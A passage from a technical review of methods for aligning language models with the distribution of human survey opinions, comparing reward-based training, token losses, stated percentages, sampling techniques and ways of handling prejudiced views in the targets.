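*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes group distributional preference optimization, a form of preference training meant to align a model with the distribution of preferences in a group. It starts from preferences rather than the survey shares that the witness advantage needs.

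### A model that reasons as a survey respondent

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, applied GRPO to real survey answers. Each prompt describes a respondent from OpinionQA through up to 12 traits, such as age, religion and party, and asks the model, Qwen3 4B, to reason briefly and then answer as that person. The model writes eight replies per prompt. Each reply earns 1 point if it matches the person's real answer, 0.1 for the right format, and a distribution reward:

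distribution reward = group's share for the answer − model's recent share for it in that group

The program picks the group at random from those the respondent belongs to, such as Republicans. A training batch has only 16 prompts drawn from 174 questions, so it rarely includes the same question twice. Ma and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the model's answers for each question and group. For questions with ordered options, the reward uses cumulative shares.

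They compared this with both GRPO without the distribution reward and a forward-KL loss on next-token probabilities, which makes the model answer immediately. They did not test group distributional preference optimization. The last row of the table comes from a simple check that ignores all traits and draws each respondent's answer from the overall survey result.

| | Known questions: accuracy | JSD | Profile correlation | New questions: accuracy | JSD | Profile correlation |
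|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.399 | 0.1688 | 0.218 | 0.515 | 0.1198 | 0.231 |
| Accuracy reward only | 0.516 | 0.1036 | 0.301 | 0.535 | 0.1030 | 0.310 |
| With distribution reward | 0.524 | 0.0679 | 0.329 | 0.531 | 0.0879 | 0.328 |
| Forward KL on tokens | 0.472 | 0.0075 | 0.077 | 0.459 | 0.0309 | 0.062 |
| Overall result for everyone | 0.464 | 0.0071 | −0.001 | 0.513 | 0.0062 | 0.012 |

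The profile correlation measures whether simulated groups differ from the overall result in the same direction as real groups. If Republicans choose an option more often than the public does, the simulated Republicans should too. A value of 1 means the simulated differences are proportional to the real ones, and a value of 0 means they are unrelated.

Adding the distribution reward lowered the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) by 34.5% on known questions and 14.6% on new ones, with almost no change in accuracy. The JSD fell in all three training runs. Training with the token loss, however, gave a JSD about nine times lower on known questions and almost three times lower on new ones.

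One reason may be that Ma and colleagues follow the original GRPO method and divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of eight replies. Suppose a question has two unordered options, the person answered A, and the model's recent share of A is 20 points too high. An A earns 0.8 and a B earns 0.2, plus the same format reward. Without the distribution reward, they would earn 1 and 0. But the division makes the advantages practically the same in both cases, because only the order of the two rewards matters. The distribution reward can reverse that order only if the model's share is off by more than 50 points. It has more influence on questions with three or more options, where it also ranks the wrong answers. Arabi and colleagues left out the division because it would discard the size of their reward, which shows how far the model is from the target.

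### Which result matters for which use?

On this evidence, the token loss is the better choice for a researcher who only wants the percentages for a whole population. Its lower accuracy is not a serious objection, because a model can't both match the distribution and maximize accuracy when the traits don't predict the answer.

The low JSD is misleading for comparing groups. The check that ignores every trait had a JSD of 0.0071, because groups answer many questions similarly. The model trained with the token loss did no better than this check, and its profile correlation of 0.077 was below the untrained model's 0.218. A researcher who used it to find where Democrats and Republicans disagree would learn very little. The model trained with the distribution reward is better for this purpose, though its correlation of 0.329 is still modest and doesn't guarantee differences of the right size.

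Training for accuracy alone raised the correlation from 0.218 in the untrained model to 0.301. Real individual answers contain information about how traits relate to opinions, and a model trained to match them learns some of it. The distribution reward added only 0.028. When Ma and colleagues compared the models trained with and without it topic by topic in one of the three runs, the reward raised the correlation in 7 of 12 cases.

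The token loss may also have had an unfair disadvantage. Its prompts listed all of a person's traits, but the target was the answer distribution of just one of the person's groups, chosen at random. Suppose party shifts an answer by 24 points and the other 11 traits make no difference. Party is chosen one time in 12, so the target shifts by only 2 points on average, and the model learns to understate the effect of party. Suh and colleagues named a single group in each prompt and used that group's own distribution, and their models learned some differences between levels of education. Ma and colleagues caution that their two methods differ in prompt, starting point and training schedule as well as in the objective. The low correlation is therefore good evidence against this setup, but not against token losses in general.

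Sampled rewards have a clearer advantage when each simulated respondent needs their own answer and a reason for it, because the token loss trains the model to answer without reasoning. The advantage is small so far. On new questions, the model trained with the distribution reward matched the real person's answer 53.1% of the time, compared with 51.5% before any training.

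## What does training the stated distribution teach?

A reply such as "A: 70%, B: 30%" states a whole distribution, so a training program can compare that one reply with the survey result, without the group of sampled answers that the witness advantage needs. The model can also reason at any length before it writes the percentages. But the percentages are text, and the usual loss for text ignores the size of a numerical error.

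### Why 69 is no better than 10

Suppose 70% of people chose A, and two models write "70" with a probability of 0.6. In the other 40% of replies, the first model writes "69" and the second writes "10". Ordinary next-token training uses cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct text:

loss = −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 for both models

The first model is off by 0.4 percentage points on average and the second by 24, but they have the same loss. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to cross-entropy treating digits as unrelated categories.

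One remedy adds a penalty for distance. *DEL* (2026) describes a version that works digit by digit:

loss = cross-entropy + α × Σ p(d) × |d − correct digit|, summed over the digits d at each position

For a target of 70, the loss now penalizes probability on a first digit of 6 less than probability on a 1. But this penalty ignores place value. A 6 in the first position counts as an error of 1 but changes the number by 10, while a 9 in the second position counts as an error of 9 and changes the number by 9. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) compares the values of whole numeric tokens instead. This should solve the problem for models that represent 70 as one token, but not for those that split it into a 7 and a 0.

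### A reward for the finished percentages

The other remedy is to wait until the model has finished, read the percentages from its reply, and score them:

reward = −divergence between the stated percentages and the target

Chen and colleagues do this for single numbers, using squared error instead of the divergence. If the target is 100, an answer of 101 scores better than 200, although each differs from the target by one token. Their method beat the digit-level losses, but they tested it on predictions from data tables and computer code, not on opinions.

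The program can't differentiate through the written text, so it needs reinforcement learning. GRPO works without the complications of the previous section, because different replies to the same prompt get different scores. With a 70/30 target and total variation distance (TV) as the divergence, three replies would score as follows:

| Stated percentages | Reward | Advantage, after subtracting the average of −0.12 |
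|---|---|---|
| 69 / 31 | −0.01 | +0.11 |
| 80 / 20 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 95 / 5 | −0.25 | −0.13 |

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat its highest-scoring reply. That ruins a distribution built from sampled answers, but it is harmless when the model states the distribution, since it should give the same percentages every time.

The two objectives also teach a model to handle uncertainty differently. Suppose a model can't tell whether a group splits 70/30 or 30/70, and both are equally likely. Cross-entropy teaches it to write 70/30 half the time and 30/70 the other half, which gives an average Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.041 from the truth. A reward based on JSD teaches it to write 50/50 every time, which lowers the average to 0.021. The compromise is a better forecast, but a model that can't tell two groups apart will learn to give both the same percentages.

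### Confidence in an answer, or a share of people?

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write several answers in one reply, each with a confidence. For a patient with fever who is coughing up blood, the model might list tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. The reward is

reward = number of correct answers − average of (confidence − correctness)²

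where correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is a Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts.

They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on medical diagnosis, on programming, and on trivia questions with some of the necessary information removed. In diagnosis, the model trained to list three answers in one reply gave 0.77 correct answers per list on average, compared with 0.65 across three separate replies from a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. The list took 510 tokens, and the three separate replies took 1,378. But the first answer listed was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

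Training with the Brier score made the stated confidences much more accurate. For the first diagnosis, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.16 without it and 0.01 with it. On the trivia questions, the gap was still 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. The three confidences tended to add up to 1 even though all three answers were usually wrong, and training didn't change this. This wouldn't be a problem for opinions, because survey shares do add up to 1.

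These confidences estimate the chance that an answer is correct, not the share of people who would give it, so the study doesn't train a model on public opinion. The Brier score would carry over, however. Suppose the program picks one respondent at random and scores the stated percentages against that person's answer, adding up the squared errors for all the options. The average penalty is

Σ (stated share − true share)² + Σ true share × (1 − true share)

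The model can't change the second sum, and the first is zero only when the stated shares are correct. With a 70/30 target, the average loss is 0.42 for stating 70/30 and 0.60 for stating 100/0. Rewarding a sampled answer for matching an individual respondent's would teach the model to give A, the 70% answer, every time. A model that states a distribution could therefore learn from individual respondents, which would be useful when too few people share a combination of traits to give a reliable percentage.

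### Evi-DA: inferring a country's answers from related questions

Few researchers have trained models directly on stated opinion distributions. Other rewards use survey shares, but usually to score a single answer. One comparison method in *ACE-Align* (2026) gives each answer a reward equal to its survey share, which again favors always giving the most common answer.

The clearest exception is Evi-DA, a method from Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-based Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models*. Given a country and a new question, Evi-DA finds up to ten related questions in the World Values Survey and puts that country's answers in the prompt. To show what kind of people chose each option, it also labels the option low, medium or high on each of eight scales from the political scientist Christian Welzel, which cover matters such as attitudes to authority and personal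 autonomy.

The model then predicts the eight labels for each option of the new question, and after that writes a percentage for each. For training, the program hides the answers to a World Values Survey question and has the model predict them. The GRPO reward is a weighted sum of the share of correct labels, 1 − JSD for the percentages, and two checks of the output format.

Pham and colleagues tested six models on 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and on 200 questions from 2025 about topics that the World Values Survey doesn't cover, such as music and food. The table gives the average JSD, which here has a maximum of 1.

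| Method | Pew questions | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| First-token probabilities after training with a KL loss | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 sampled answers | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Stated percentages | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Evi-DA without training | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Evi-DA with training | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Most of the improvement over plain stated percentages came before any training. Reinforcement learning lowered the average error by only 0.02 on the Pew questions and 0.01 on the new topics. It lowered Qwen3 32B's error on the new topics from 0.23 to 0.16, but it made two of the smaller models worse. The survey evidence mattered much more. Without it, the average error on new topics was 0.44, worse than simply asking for percentages.

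The comparison with the KL loss is also uneven, because the model trained on token probabilities wasn't given the related survey results. Pham and colleagues didn't train a model to state percentages without the evidence and the value labels, so the experiment can't show how much a model would learn from the reward alone.

They also report that training made Qwen3 32B less biased towards Western countries. Its error fell from 0.23 to 0.12 for the United States and from 0.43 to 0.31 for Vietnam, but the gap between the two countries only narrowed from 0.20 to 0.19.

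### Correcting the percentages outside the model

A researcher can also correct the model's output without retraining the model. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) fit a regression that estimates the human share for an option from the model's share. If the model gives an option 60% and 25% of people chose it, that pair is one training example. They then use the regression to adjust the model's shares on new questions and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

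The table compares three ways of getting a distribution from a model: asking for percentages three times and averaging the results, asking for a single answer five times, and asking for a single answer to each of five paraphrases of the question. It gives averages for five models on three surveys. The score is based on Wasserstein distance, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Method | No group in prompt: before | After | Group in prompt: before | After |
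|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 80.1 | 85.1 | 81.1 | 86.2 |
| Five repeated answers | 64.0 | 84.6 | 64.0 | 84.7 |
| Five paraphrases | 64.1 | 84.6 | 66.4 | 84.8 |

The correction added about 20 points to each of the two methods that ask for single answers and 5 points to stated percentages, which left all three nearly equal. On OpinionQA, the corrected single answers did slightly better than the corrected percentages.

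The regression uses only the model's share for an option, not the question, so it can't add any knowledge about a particular issue. It can make a one-sided distribution more even, and that alone may explain much of the gain. On the World Values Survey, with no group in the prompt, 9 of the 15 combinations of model and method had exactly the same corrected score, 80.3, most likely because the regression gave every option the same share, whatever the model's output. The corrected scores therefore don't necessarily show that the choice of distribution hardly matters once a researcher has some survey data.

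Kambhatla and colleagues also found that one to ten survey results were enough to fit a useful correction. So few results can show that a model exaggerates, but they contain little information about what people think. The correction also made the match worse for some demographic groups.

### Turning percentages into answers

Some simulations need individual answers. The simplest solution is an external sampler, an ordinary program that draws answers at random from the stated percentages. Apart from sampling noise, any error then comes from the forecast.

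Drawing each answer separately loses the connections between a person's opinions. If half the population supports two policies and the other half opposes both, separate draws will produce a quarter of respondents who support only the first and a quarter who support only the second. To avoid this, the model has to state new percentages for the second question based on the answer to the first.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, have the model do more of the sampling. Their method, verbalized rejection sampling, adapts a standard statistical technique. A program proposes A or B with equal probability. The prompt describes the target distribution, the 50/50 proposal distribution and the proposed answer. The model reasons in words, then replies T to accept the proposal or F to reject it. The program repeats this until it has enough accepted answers.

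In standard rejection sampling, the chance of accepting a proposed answer x is

accept(x) = target(x) / (M × proposal(x))

where M is the largest ratio of target to proposal for any answer. For a 70/30 target, M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The model should therefore accept every A and 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, of the Bs.

The model still has to make a random choice about each B, but its errors have a smaller effect on the result. If it accepts 53% of the Bs instead of 43%, B makes up about 35% of the accepted answers instead of 30%. The method can't correct a model that always makes the same choice. If the model accepts every B, the result is 50/50, and if it rejects every B, the result is 100/0.

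Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities of drawing a 1, from 0% to 100%, with 100 draws for each. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average TV fell from 0.196 with direct sampling to 0.060 with the method. With only 100 draws per target, even a perfect sampler would have averaged about 0.03. The method also reduced the error for the other three models, usually by more than half.

Part of the benefit came from the wording of the prompt. When every proposal was a 1, so that the program supplied no randomness, Llama's error was 0.117, still well below that of direct sampling. The model often wrongly left M out of the acceptance probability, but telling it to include M raised the error of the full method slightly, to 0.073.

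Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a model with access to a programming tool can use it to draw true random samples. That is the better choice for survey work, because verbalized rejection sampling already needs a program to make the random proposals, and the same program could draw from the stated percentages in one step. The experiments also cover only numerical distributions given in the prompt.

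### A forecaster or a plural model?

Training the stated distribution may teach a model to forecast opinion without making its own answers reflect the range of human opinion. A model that correctly states that 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B may still answer A every time someone asks for its own view, so the minority view never appears in those answers. An external sampler that draws from the stated distribution makes the combined system's answers vary, but it doesn't change what the model writes in an ordinary conversation.

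The objection matters much less for survey work. A pollster wants to know how a population would answer, so the model's own choice is irrelevant. A forecast is also easy to check against a real survey. Pham and colleagues defend their estimates on these grounds, as descriptions that can help researchers pilot a survey, and warn against reading them as what people should think. But being factual also limits a forecast, because anyone who lowers the stated share of a harmful view makes the forecast false.

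In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested this use on American political polling without training the model. They took 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, what percentage of the group would give each answer. They also asked it, in 20 separate calls, to reason and answer as one member of the group.

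The stated percentages were closer to the real answers in 77.3% of the combinations, and their Wasserstein distance from those answers was 0.107 lower on average. The simulated individuals varied far too little, and often all 20 gave the same answer, while the stated percentages showed slightly too much disagreement. The simulated individuals were sometimes closer when a real group was nearly unanimous, because a model that always gives the majority answer is then almost right. The comparison slightly favors the stated percentages, since 20 answers are a small sample. Even 20 random draws from the true distribution of an evenly split yes-or-no question would differ from the true percentage by about 9 points on average.

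The forecasts were not yet accurate enough to replace a poll. Their Wasserstein distance averaged 0.090 and reached 0.396 at worst. The error in a group's mean answer averaged 0.147 and reached 0.846 at worst. These two sets of figures must use different scales, since the Wasserstein distance between two distributions can't be smaller than the difference between their means. Errors were larger for conservative groups, while gender and race made little difference to the overall distance. The model may also have seen some of the results in training, because the survey came out in March 2023 and the training data runs to October of that year.

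Gong and colleagues could partly predict where the forecasts would fail. A statistical model given only the question, the group and the type of prompt explained 53% of the variation in the forecasts' error, measured by Wasserstein distance, on new questions. A pollster could use such predictions to decide which questions to put to real people. For the simulated individuals, the same approach did worse than assuming the average error every time. Simulated individuals remain useful for studies in which the researcher asks follow-up questions, or shows a respondent a political message and asks again.

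## Does correcting one distribution correct the others?

Training a model's answer probabilities can also change its sampled answers and the percentages it writes, but how much depends on how similar the tasks are. When every reply is a single letter and the model doesn't reason first, the next-token and sampled distributions are the same, so correcting one corrects the other. A written estimate such as "70%" uses different tokens and usually a different prompt, so correcting the answer probabilities may leave it unchanged or make it worse.

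### What researchers have tested

Each row of the table is a kind of training, and each column is a kind of test. The figures in the first two rows come from the small Qwen model that Arabi and colleagues trained to draw from mathematical distributions. The figure in the last row comes from Pham and colleagues' work on stated opinions.

| Training acts on | Next-token distribution | Sampled distribution | Stated distribution |
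|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Better, including on new survey questions | Better for short answers: excess TV from 0.483 to 0.094 | No known test |
| Sampled answers | Better for short answers: TV from 0.37 to 0.09 | Better: excess TV from 0.483 to 0.161 | No better: excess TV 0.945–0.959 before, 0.957 after |
| Stated percentages | No known test | No known test | Slightly better: JSD from 0.18 to 0.16 |

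Most work on real survey data trains and evaluates a model on the same type of distribution. Cao and colleagues, for example, trained a model on option probabilities, then evaluated it on those probabilities and on its single most likely option.

The two cells that link next-token probabilities with samples are less informative than they look. Arabi and colleagues measured the fall from 0.37 to 0.09 by calculating the model's probability of every valid answer, for 27 training targets with at most 12 possible outcomes. This calculation gives the sampled distribution without sampling noise, but because the answers are only a few tokens long, it measures nearly the same thing as the next-token probabilities. Baldelli and colleagues found that training on token probabilities also improved the distribution of 1,000 separate draws, but with reasoning switched off. Neither study shows what happens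 when a model reasons for several hundred tokens before it answers.

The only test of stated distributions after training on samples is hardly informative either. Arabi and colleagues asked the model to list five outcomes with their probabilities and then drew answers from the list. Before training, a program could read only 5% to 45% of the lists, depending on the prompt, so the error was close to its maximum. Training on samples evidently didn't teach the model to write usable lists. But the model had 1.5 billion parameters and could barely do the task beforehand, so we can't tell from this test whether such training would make a larger model's good estimates worse.

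### Family Feud answers

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) comes closer to testing transfer on human answers. It uses Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. One of its two datasets has 8,714 questions from the American game show *Family Feud*, each with answers from 100 people. For example, when asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 said newspapers and 4 said road signs.

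Jo trained on a tenth of the questions. The loss was based on the probability of each successive token of an answer, with extra weight on the first. One test summed the model's unrescaled probabilities for the answers people had given. This sum, the option mass, was close to zero on almost every question before training. Afterwards it was clearly higher but still far from 1. The average distance from the human answers, calculated over the listed answers only, was 0.45, which implies an average option mass of at least 0.10.

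In the other test, the model doesn't see the list of answers. It generates 100 short replies to each question, and those with similar meanings are grouped, so that "umbrella" and "parasol" count as one answer. On new questions, the mean TV distance from the human answers fell from about 0.74 before training to 0.67 after it. The share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30% to 20%. On the training questions, the mean TV distance was 0.60 and the share without a match was 10%.

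About half of the 7 points comes from finding a matching answer more often. A question with no match has a TV of 1. Without those questions, the original average is about 0.63 instead of 0.74, and the average after training is 0.59. The model got better at producing answers that people give, but only a little better at estimating how many people give them.

This still doesn't test the sampled distribution. The 100 replies only supply the candidate answers. Jo then weights each candidate by the model's token probabilities and rescales the totals to sum to 1, so an answer that came up 60 times doesn't automatically get a weight of 60%. Counting the same replies could have produced a different distribution.

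### Do letters change what a model writes?

Jo also trained the model on the answer letters of OpinionQA. On new questions, the Wasserstein distance was 0.13, compared with an average of 0.22 for the untrained model. To see whether the training affected ordinary replies, Jo asked eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. Two were about political opinions on the death penalty and universal healthcare. The replies were not discernibly different from the untrained model's.

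The same training did affect the model's results on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice. On nearly all of the 15 topics shown, the model became less accurate and spread its probability more evenly over the answer letters. The training seems to have changed how the model chooses letters, even on unrelated questions, without changing its prose.

However, eight questions are very few, and reading the replies for general trends could easily miss a modest change in opinion. Even if somebody had classified every reply as for or against, a shift from 70/30 to 60/40 would be hard to distinguish from chance with 100 replies before and 100 after.

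Training on words had more visible effects. The model that learned from *Family Feud* gave shorter replies to all sorts of requests. It left about one story in three unfinished and usually started jokes without reaching the punchline. So training on short answers can change open-ended text, though here it mainly made the text shorter.

Baldelli and colleagues found more useful transfer. They trained models on random numbers, then made 102 open-ended requests, such as for a city or an animal, 100 times each. They counted how many possible first tokens it took to cover 90% of the model's probability, and how many different complete answers the model gave. The table gives the averages before and after training on token probabilities.

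| | First tokens, before | After | Different answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 3.5 | 536.2 | 10.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 | 63.0 | 5.8% | 40.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.0 | 289.0 | 36.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.0 | 711.2 | 56.9% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 85.6 | 36.4% | 18.8% |

In the first three models, both measures rose. In Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B, the first token became much more varied, but the finished answers became less varied. A researcher who looked only at the first token would have concluded that the training had worked for all five models. The training had no human target, so more varied answers weren't necessarily more accurate.

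In a related test, models had to write medical multiple-choice questions and put the correct answer under A, B, C and D equally often. After training on token probabilities, the TV from an even split fell from 0.284 to 0.184 for Qwen3 14B but rose from 0.066 to 0.187 for Llama 3.2 3B. The training also lowered the share of questions that a program could read in seven of the 12 models.

A distribution can improve on one measure and get worse on another. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) fine-tuned two models on World Values Survey answers. Accuracy rose by 8 to 15 percentage points and the Wasserstein distance fell, from 0.69 to 0.55 for the larger model, but the answers became less spread out. The training moved the models towards always giving the most common answer, which can lower the distance if their original answers were centred in the wrong place.

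### Why a statement may not follow

The prompt's format is one obstacle, though not always a serious one. When Baldelli and colleagues reworded their prompts in four ways, the trained models' worst results were still better than the untrained models' best. Arabi and colleagues had more mixed results. Removing the list of valid answers from prompts about new kinds of distribution reduced the improvement from training by only about a quarter. But in an earlier trial on one of those kinds, using a different prompt that also lacked the list, training hardly reduced the error, and the share of valid replies fell from 64% to 40%.

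Reasoning is a bigger obstacle, because a loss on the answer letter immediately after the question does not directly train the arguments that lead to a reasoning model's final answer.

Stating a distribution also draws on different knowledge than answering the question does. To estimate how Americans divide on a question, a model can recall a poll or a news report and write the digits. To answer the question itself, it can rely on tendencies it learned in post-training. A loss on the answer tokens A and B contains no term for the digits of "70%", so training on it can change the stated percentages only through the weights that both tasks share. This explanation fits chat models, whose post-training made their sampled answers worse but left them able to state distributions fairly well. Nobody seems to have tested it on opinion questions by training a model on one task and measuring the other.

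A model trained on human choices can match the distribution of people's answers well and still do poorly on other measures. Huang and colleagues ranked one such model, Centaur, second of 20 on this match, but 18th when they scored each answer individually. These ranks compare Centaur with other models, not with itself before training. According to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, Centaur, like a base model, does better when people disagree and worse when they nearly all agree.

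Narrow training can damage other kinds of reply. Huang and colleagues also tested Socrates, a family of models fine-tuned on social-science survey data. On multiple-choice questions from an economics contest, the 14-billion-parameter version trained directly on people's answers scored 0%, while the version trained on preferences between answers scored 70%. Since guessing would score above zero, the first version had probably stopped giving usable answers to such questions. A model in that state is unlikely to write good percentages, regardless of what it learned in training.

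For a correction to transfer from stated distributions to sampled answers, a model that has learned to write "70% A, 30% B" still has to turn those percentages into a random choice. It could state the percentages in its reasoning and then draw from them, but GPT-4o failed to draw from percentages even when they were in its prompt.

### Penalties for disagreement

Instead of hoping for transfer, a researcher could add a term to the loss that pulls two of the distributions together:

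loss = distance(target, trained distribution) + λ × distance(stated, sampled)

The weight λ sets how much the agreement counts. The second term is a form of consistency training, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines as any training without labelled answers that encourages similar outputs from related prompts or sampling methods. It is attractive for survey work because it needs no human data, so it could apply to questions that no pollster has asked.

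But the penalty measures only whether the model's distributions agree with each other, and they can agree without matching the target. In the earlier example, the target is 70/30, the sampled answers split 80/20 and the stated percentages are 65/35. The penalty would fall to zero in any of the last three rows.

| | Sampled | Stated | Penalty (TV) | Sampled error | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
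| Before training | 80/20 | 65/35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Only the samples change | 65/35 | 65/35 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only the statement changes | 80/20 | 80/20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both collapse | 100/0 | 100/0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In a collapsed model, the statement is probably the easier of the two to change. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the sampled share p and the stated share s of answer A. Its gradient on A's lead in logits over B is

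2 × (p − s) × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.80 and s = 0.65, this is 0.048. With p = 0.999, it is only 0.0007, although p and s are much further apart. The samples that most need correcting would hardly change, and the penalty could fall mainly because the model started to overstate the majority.

The nearest tested example concerns a model's confidence in its answers, not public opinion. In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) trained three models to state the confidence that their token probabilities implied. They replaced the stated confidence in a model's reply with the probability of the answer letter, then used preference training to favour the edited reply over the original, without using the correct answers.

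After training, the average gap between stated confidence and token probability across four question sets fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, but rose from 23.0 to 48.9 for Mistral 7B and from 38.7 to 44.0 for Llama 3.2 3B. Gemma's improvement is doubtful because both of its measures were already mostly between 90% and 100%, and the training may only have taught it to state high confidence every time. Mistral also became less accurate on all four sets. The method moves what the model states towards its token probabilities. For a chat model's opinions, this would often replace a fair estimate with one that puts nearly all the probability on one answer.

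Freezing the better distribution would prevent this. A researcher could record the model's stated percentages before training and use them as a fixed target for its samples, so that the statements couldn't drift during training to reduce the penalty. No published study has tested this on opinions. At best, the samples would become as accurate as the statements, which for GPT-4o on Pew questions would have reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.22. Stated percentages would be a bad target for the base models in the SubPOP study, because they were mostly less accurate than those models' letter probabilities.

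Where survey results exist, the penalty is largely unnecessary. TV obeys the triangle inequality:

TV(stated, sampled) ≤ TV(stated, target) + TV(target, sampled)

If training brings both distributions within 0.05 of the human answers, the two distributions can't be more than 0.10 apart. A researcher with survey data can therefore train each distribution directly on that data, and use the frozen statements only for questions that have no survey data.

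## What does the choice change when the target includes prejudiced or harmful views?

A model trained to match survey answers also learns from the prejudiced ones. Suppose 20% of a surveyed group agrees with a prejudiced statement about a minority and 80% disagrees. Whether the model voices the prejudice or only reports it depends largely on which distribution the training adjusts.

### Two thousand endorsements or one statistic

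Suppose 20% of the target group agrees with a prejudiced or harmful statement, and 10,000 people ask the model, in separate conversations, whether it agrees. If the model's sampled answers match the target, about 2,000 people will get a reply that endorses the statement. Matching the next-token distribution has the same effect when the model always answers with a single letter. If people instead ask a model that has learned to state the distribution how the group's answers divide, it tells all 10,000 that about 20% agree, without endorsing the statement.

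The better result depends on the use. A social scientist piloting a questionnaire about prejudice needs some simulated respondents who hold the prejudiced view, and may want to ask them why. The prompt tells the model to answer as a member of the group, and the scientist knows the reply is a simulation.

A one-in-five chance of a prejudiced reply doesn't help someone who wants advice about a dispute with a neighbour from that minority. Two people with the same question could get opposite answers by chance. A person who asks about five such statements has a 67% chance of getting at least one endorsement, if the answers are independent. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper on how models could reflect disagreement among people, accept that this kind of randomness is undesirable when a developer needs tight control over a model's behaviour.

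A journalist who wants to know how common a prejudiced or harmful view is needs a percentage. A model can state one directly, such as 20%, but a single sampled answer gives almost no information about it.

### Capping the harmful share

A developer may want to keep most of the survey's spread of opinion but limit the harmful part. The simplest way is to cap the harmful share of the target, for example by lowering it from 20% to 2%. The same cap has very different effects in different uses.

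| Use | Target of 20% | Target capped at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, from sampled answers | 2,000 endorsements in 10,000 conversations | 200 endorsements |
| Simulation, from sampled answers | Correct level of prejudice | One tenth of the real level |
| Report, from stated percentages | "About 20% agree", which is true | "About 2% agree", which is false |

The cap also hides differences between groups. If 20% of one group and 5% of another agree with a prejudiced statement, a 2% cap gives both groups the same target, and a simulation would make them look equally prejudiced.

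Capping a stated distribution is both misleading and unnecessary. The developer can leave the forecast at 20% and decide separately whether a program should draw answers from it. If the answers are for ordinary users, the program can apply the cap when it draws them, and the accurate percentage remains available to anyone who needs it.

Models may already understate prejudiced or harmful views, even if nobody has chosen to cap them. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that synthetic survey respondents showed lower authoritarianism and more favourable attitudes to the environment than real ones. They also reported implausibly high interest in politics: "Quite interested" made up 79.7% of Gemini's answers and 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's, but only 33.2% of human answers. This fits earlier evidence that preference training moves survey answers towards what is socially desirable, though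 the study's design can't separate that cause from others. If preference training is the cause, training on an uncapped survey would partly reverse the shift and raise the share of prejudiced answers above the model's starting level.

### Making one error cost more than the other

Instead of changing the target, a developer can change what each kind of error costs. The usual losses already treat the two directions unequally. Suppose 5% of people choose a harmful option and the model gives it 0.1% of the time. With two options,

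forward KL = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.001) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.999) ≈ 0.148 nats

reverse KL = 0.001 ln(0.001/0.05) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.95) ≈ 0.046 nats

The model's share is 4.9 points too low. The table compares this with a share that is 4.9 points too high.

| Model's share of the harmful answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.148 | 0.046 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 9.9% | 0.016 | 0.020 |

Forward KL penalizes a model about nine times as much for giving the harmful answer too rarely as for giving it too often. This helps to repair a collapsed chat model, but the penalty is just as large when safety training removed the answer on purpose, so forward KL restores that answer too.

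A harm-asymmetric loss works in the opposite direction by multiplying the penalty for overproducing the harmful answer by some weight. A weight of 9 would make the penalties for the two errors in the table about equal. But it wouldn't change the optimum for a model that can match the target, because the loss is still zero at exactly 5%.

The weight changes the optimum when the model can't match every target. Suppose 10% of one group and 30% of another endorse the prejudiced statement, the groups are equally common in the training data, and the model can't tell them apart. With ordinary forward KL, the best single share is the average, 20%. With a weight of 9 on overproduction, it is

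(9 × 10% + 1 × 30%) / 10 = 12%

The model now understates prejudice by 8 points on average, although every target in the training data is accurate.

The effect is stronger if training uses the answers of individual respondents. Each respondent either agrees or disagrees, so a predicted share of 20% is too high for everyone who disagrees and too low for everyone who agrees. With the same weight, the optimum becomes

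0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 9) ≈ 2.7%

This is nearly the same as the 2% cap. A developer who applied this loss to stated percentages would train the model to report false figures, even if it had learned the correct ones.

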